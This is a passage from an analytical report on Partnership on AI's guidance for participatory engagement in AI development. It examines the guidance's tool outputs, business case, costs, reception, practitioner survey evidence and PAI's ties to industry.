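Testers also find that the chatbot misunderstands a regional dialect, and the supplier traces the fault to the pretrained model. PAI recommends joining other companies that have customized the same model to get such problems fixed. This makes sense, because one energy supplier has little influence over a large AI developer. But the other companies may be competitors, and a fix could take months. PAI does not suggest a specific stopgap, such as sending affected customers straight to a human.

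The output contains about 70 recommendations, several of them repeats, in no order of priority. It still omits three important steps for the supplier: telling participants afterwards what it did with their findings, budgeting for the whole engagement, and stopping other teams from reusing participants' data without consent. PAI recommends all three in outputs for other objectives, so a team planning a risk assessment would benefit from reading the oversight output too.

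### How much the advice changes with the model

For a risk and failure assessment, the choice of model type makes little difference.

| Part of the output | Narrow-purpose | Advanced or general-purpose | Customized pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Easier to specify participants | Harder to specify participants | May be easier; the original model's developer may have to fix some problems |
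| Incentives and risks | Participants worry about their credibility; the company should acknowledge past harms | Same as narrow-purpose | Drops both points; adds unfamiliar leaders, staff training and team biases |
| Key actors, capacity and relationship | Same for all three | Same for all three | Same for all three |
| Assessment | Opposing feedback; uncertainty about how to use it | Same as narrow-purpose | Adds limits on what participants can change, faults in the pretrained model and joint pressure on its developer |

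The narrow-purpose and general-purpose outputs differ by one sentence in the introduction. PAI puts models that could assist a biological or cyber attack in the advanced category, so its advice for testing them is almost identical to its advice for testing a film recommender. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since people need fair pay and an accessible venue whatever they are testing. But the output does not cover how a company that asks outsiders to probe a model for dangerous biological knowledge should decide whom to trust with the answers.

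The version for customized models adds useful material, but its omissions are hard to explain. A supplier that once wrongly disconnected customers has as much to acknowledge as any AI developer, and Partnership on AI's *Summary Guidance and Cautions* advises companies to research their past dealings with a community, whatever type of model they use.

PAI probably assembled the outputs from shared blocks of text. All three risk assessments include a sentence about "these financial gains", but nothing before it mentions any. The same sentence makes sense in the data collection outputs, where it follows a remark about the value of datasets. The recommended practices for data collection are identical for all three model types. Those for market studies vary more, with the general-purpose version adding advice on opting out, accessible venues and the reuse of participants' data.

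A note in the interactive tool describes it as "a brainstorming tool and not … a definitive guide". This is more accurate than the launch announcement, in which Partnership on AI (PAI) promised custom guidance that developers "can implement immediately". PAI labels the tool as a resource for experienced practitioners, who are better able to notice what its output leaves out. It also directs newcomers to the tool, but tells them to read the booklet first.

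## The business case, the reception and the evidence from companies

A team can follow this advice only if its leaders provide the time and money. PAI argues for this in its edition for business leaders, mostly by appealing to the company's own interests.

### The case to business leaders

Partnership on AI begins with a forecast that AI revenue will reach at least $1.5 trillion in 2040, and warns that companies will earn less of it if the public finds their products useless, biased or harmful. It claims that participatory engagement reduces harms and reputational risks, improves products and increases consumers' trust. The forecast doesn't estimate how much engagement would add to a company's sales.

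The claim about harm is the most plausible of these. Outsiders notice problems that developers miss, and PAI suggests that workers and unions could point out threats to jobs and rights before a company deploys a system. But PAI describes no company that avoided a loss this way. It explains that successes "are not shared as frequently", whereas harms often make headlines. That is fair, since a harm that never happened is hard to report, but executives still have no figure to weigh against the cost of engagement.

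Partnership on AI (PAI) uses closed captions in its edition for newcomers to illustrate how engagement can lead to better products. Captions help people with hearing difficulties and anyone without reliable audio. They are a good example of a feature for a marginalized group that many others turned out to want, but they are weaker evidence for engagement, because PAI does not say whether consulting deaf people led to captions or improved them.

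The claim about trust has the least support. PAI expects people who take part to develop some loyalty to the company, which could lead more people to adopt its products. But an engagement may involve only a few dozen people, and other customers will hear of it only if the company publicises it, which again risks participant washing. PAI also warns in its principles that even useful engagement may not build trust.

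### What engagement costs

PAI tells leaders to think of the cost of participatory engagement as "hundreds of thousands rather than millions" of dollars, which it says is usually a small percentage of a research and development budget. PAI does not break the figure down or say whether it covers one project or a year's work. An engagement that costs $300,000 would take 0.3% of a $100 million research budget but 15% of a $2 million one, so the reassurance suits large companies better than start-ups.

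Some of these costs also recur. *The urban right to AI* notes that many participatory projects depend on training, facilitation, translation and sustained pay for participants. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of studies, adds that good subject experts are expensive and have little time. It also reports that practitioners are often unsure what procedures, approvals and safeguards they need before they can involve users in testing. A bigger budget would not remove this obstacle, but the Guidance could help, since much of it consists of questions to settle in advance.

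PAI concedes several other drawbacks. Careful interviews take time, so a competitor may release its product first, and a slower team may come into conflict with the rest of the company. Participants may leak details despite a non-disclosure agreement, or publicly criticise the product if the company rejects their ideas. Their input may be contradictory or impossible to apply, and staff may dismiss it as technically naive. PAI says that good planning reduces these risks and that companies should not consider them likely.

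This list appears in the edition for newcomers. The edition for business leaders says that engagement needs more time and may require the company to share more information with outsiders, but does not mention leaks, bad publicity or unusable input. An executive who read only that edition would approve a budget without knowing the main objections, and might withdraw support when one of these problems occurred.

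### Reception

Partnership on AI (PAI) reports that its chief executive called the Guidance "a new standard for tech development" at the launch. There is little public evidence that anyone else treats it as one. Digital Government Hub lists the final text, but the entry repeats PAI's description and offers no assessment.

PAI promoted the Guidance in a one-hour webinar with Park and members of the task force on 20 May 2025 (Partnership on AI, *Pathways to Inclusive AI*, 2025). On 25 June, it also promoted it at an evening reception on participatory engagement in Athens, held during FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing (Partnership on AI, 2025). Data & Society and Coworker.org, which both had people on the task force, co-hosted the reception. These events probably reached researchers and advocates who already favoured engagement, and they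 are not evidence that product teams have adopted the advice.

Searches by title found no independent review or evaluation of the final Guidance, no scholarly paper that cites it and no company that says it has used it. Companies could still be using it privately, since the tool is on a public website and a company that announced its use might be accused of participant washing.

PAI has better evidence for some of its other work. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that a NIST report cited PAI's study of how developers document foundation models. It also describes PAI's analysis of case studies from 18 organisations that support its framework for synthetic media, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered content. The annual report lists the Guidance among the year's publications but doesn't name a user. If PAI asked a few partners for similar case studies on engagement, it could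 learn which recommendations companies follow and which they drop.

Earlier versions received somewhat more attention. Researchers have analysed the 2022 white paper alongside other organisations' advice on responsible AI. The Living Library, an online collection on innovation in governance, listed the 2024 draft, again describing it in PAI's words. In February 2025, two months before the final text came out, a symposium on participatory AI in Paris included a session on PAI's guidelines.

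### What practitioners report

The most detailed evidence on current practice comes from Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, a paper for the same Athens conference. They compared the expected benefits of involving outsiders, as described in advice on responsible AI, with what practitioners say they do.

For the first part, they analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and nonprofits, and left out companies' own guidelines. Two of the documents came from PAI: the 2022 white paper and a 2023 text on AI and shared prosperity. Twenty-six organisations recommended involvement to give affected people more power over decisions, and 26 recommended it to understand the setting where a system would operate. Fewer hoped to anticipate risks (22), increase public understanding and trust (16) or allow outside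 scrutiny (15).

The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. They asked survey participants to base most of their answers on one system they had worked on, so that the answers would reflect experience rather than ideals.

Commercial motives were the most common. Practitioners involved others to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), make the system easier to use (48%) or meet customers' expectations (41%). The 28% who wanted to satisfy legal requirements ranked this, on average, as their second most important reason. Only 11% wanted to give some control to the people affected. PAI's business case presents trust as a main benefit, but only 14% of the practitioners hoped to increase public trust.

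The people involved were mostly those who mattered to sales. Typical users took part in 58% of projects and subject experts in 23%. Only 4% of practitioners involved the general public, though 28% said their system affected it. For affected non-users, the figures were 11% and 32%. The percentages in the paper's appendix imply the following counts:

| Group | Practitioners who said the system affected the group | Of these, involved the group | Involved the group among the remaining practitioners |
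|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 97 of 130 | 60 (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Affected non-users | 42 of 130 | 6 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
| General public | 37 of 130 | 3 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) |

Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the last two columns, and conclude that whether developers involve a group does not depend on whether their system affects it. That conclusion is too strong, because only five practitioners involved the general public and the test could easily have missed a real difference. The firmer finding is that 34 of the 37 practitioners who expected their system to affect the public did not involve it.

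Outside involvement also came late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which normally happen after a team has decided what the system is for. Eight of the ten interviewees also said that most outside involvement happened at later stages. None had worked with users or affected non-users to define a system's purpose. Nearly all said that managers or a client had set it, and only three had used outside input to check whether it was worth pursuing.

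Practitioners in the survey most often named the development team (44%), top executives (35%) and the legal team (35%) as deciding whom to involve. Only 9% named user experience researchers. PAI tells leaders that their existing user research is a starting point for wider engagement, but the staff who do that research seldom have the authority to expand it.

Seven interviewees said that outside input could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed, and eight saw possible conflicts with commercial interests. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management focused on the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". This is a weakness in the business case, because a company concerned about its reputation has most reason to protect people whose injuries would reach the news or reduce sales. Socially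 marginalized communities, the Guidance's main concern, often have less money to spend and less access to the press.

The sample has clear limits. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and the rest through their own online networks. 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe and 78% had worked on AI systems for three years or less. Most of the systems were for use inside an organisation, so the results may not apply to consumer products. The recruitment materials mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people interested in it. The researchers therefore suggest that practice elsewhere may be even weaker. In an earlier study that supports this, Lara Groves, a member of PAI's task force, and co-authors interviewed practitioners who favoured public participation and found that even they rarely saw it used.

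The paper appeared two months after the Guidance and does not assess it or its effects, but it does describe the conditions the Guidance has to change. Changing them may be hard, because the paper found that only 7% of practitioners used any kind of tool to support involvement, and PAI's main offer to experienced teams is an interactive tool.

### Whether companies have enough reason to change

Seven weeks before the Guidance came out, Park (2025) took a similar view of companies' incentives in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI*. Park argued that AI companies know outsiders can improve their products, but they compete to reach the market first, and no consistent incentives or guardrails make them accountable to the public. This leaves civil society groups, workers and consumers to approach companies directly, with few clear ways to do so.

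As a remedy, Park proposed a "broader infrastructure" around engagement that would include open decision-making, ways for the public to hold decision-makers to their commitments, and information in different languages and formats. It should also address people's mistrust directly, without requiring them to trust a company before they take part. The Guidance can help a company do some of this for its own projects, but it cannot create a body with the power to enforce a promise.

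Park's essay is in tension with the edition for business leaders, because companies would need less outside pressure to do engagement if it reliably paid for itself. The two can be reconciled, since a product team bears the delay immediately, while the benefits come later and go partly to people who will never be customers. The business case may be enough to get a company to fix a fault that would cost it sales, but Park's argument is stronger for other harms.

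Kallina and colleagues propose changing companies' incentives through a legally required impact assessment at the start of development, in which a company would report how it had agreed the system's purpose with affected communities. In their data, 59% of practitioners in regulated industries involved their legal team, compared with 29% elsewhere, and 17% brought in outside risk assessors, compared with 2%. But only 3% involved the general public, compared with 5% elsewhere. Affected non-users took part more often in regulated industries (17% against 5%), though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Companies seem to involve the people that compliance requires, so a law would probably have to name affected communities to bring them in.

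### Participatory projects outside companies

Newer evidence shows that earlier involvement is possible. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, mostly from universities, nonprofits and partnerships between them. Participants helped to define the problem in 85 projects, took part in governance in 72 and helped to evaluate the system in 57. Far fewer projects involved them in training models (16) or developing them (9).

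This looks far better than the research projects that Delgado and colleagues examined, few of which involved participants in shaping a system's purpose. Mushkani's selection criteria explain at least part of the difference. Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions, and did not count user testing alone, so the catalogue leaves out most weak engagement by design. Mushkani also warns that it is not a census, because the searches relied mainly on English and German sources and favoured projects with good websites. The catalogue cannot show how common participation is, but it gives companies many precedents for asking the public what to build.

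A few companies have tried something similar. *The urban right to AI* cites Collective Constitutional AI, in which the AI company Anthropic worked with users, ethicists and researchers on a set of principles for a model. The work revealed disagreements over values. It dates from 2024, before the Guidance was published, so it was not a result of the Guidance.

### PAI's closeness to industry

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from PAI in October 2020, well before the Guidance, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that PAI would never support one.

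Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programs for only two years. Lyons cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to detect deepfakes as evidence of progress, but declined to name the companies that had taken part in PAI's work on fairness. On facial recognition, Lyons said PAI decided case by case where taking a position would do the most good.

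The request for time was reasonable in 2020, but it is less persuasive six years later because PAI has still not published evidence that its engagement work changed what a member company does. More time could also address only one of the two parts of Access Now's complaint. Companies may gradually consult more people, but an organisation that needs both Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union as partners will find it hard to call for a ban that divides them. The Guidance has the same limitation, because PAI condemns some uses of AI in it but leaves each company to decide whether to withdraw a product.

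PAI has become more open about who shapes its work. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that it rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper, but PAI names the Guidance's task force, its external reviewers and many of the people who commented. The list also shows a closer tie to industry than PAI's rules on donors suggest. One task force member, Jerremy Holland, is Apple's director of AI research and was PAI's board chair in 2025, according to PAI's *Annual Report 2025*. Holland was one of 18 members and could not have dictated the text. But having the board's chair help write the Guidance makes it harder to rely on PAI's assurance that directors do not decide what its projects conclude.

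In the same year, PAI set up the SAIGE Council, a standing group of researchers and other experts who advise it on keeping its work independent and rigorous. The council may improve future publications, although an adviser has less influence than a director or a major donor.

### The Guidance's present status

Partnership on AI says on the Guidance's home page that it is "committed to updating and evolving this resource", but gives no timetable there. No revised edition has appeared.

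The program behind the Guidance may have ended. *Inclusive Research & Design*, from Partnership on AI (PAI), still describes the guidelines as due in 2024, along with learning modules on participatory practice. PAI listed the program in its site menu earlier in 2026 but had removed it by late May. The removal is weak evidence that the program ended, because PAI reorganised the site at about the same time and could have moved the work elsewhere. In 2025 PAI published guidelines on collecting demographic data in a participatory way, so its interest in the subject continued after the Guidance came out.

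Park's departure matters more because Park led both the white paper and the Guidance, and PAI would need someone else to take charge of keeping the advice current. DAIR's *Tina Park* lists Park as a research associate at DAIR, an independent AI research institute, and describes the PAI post as a former one. Upturn (2026), a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, then appointed Park as executive director from 11 May. Upturn is a PAI partner, so Park could still contribute to a revision.
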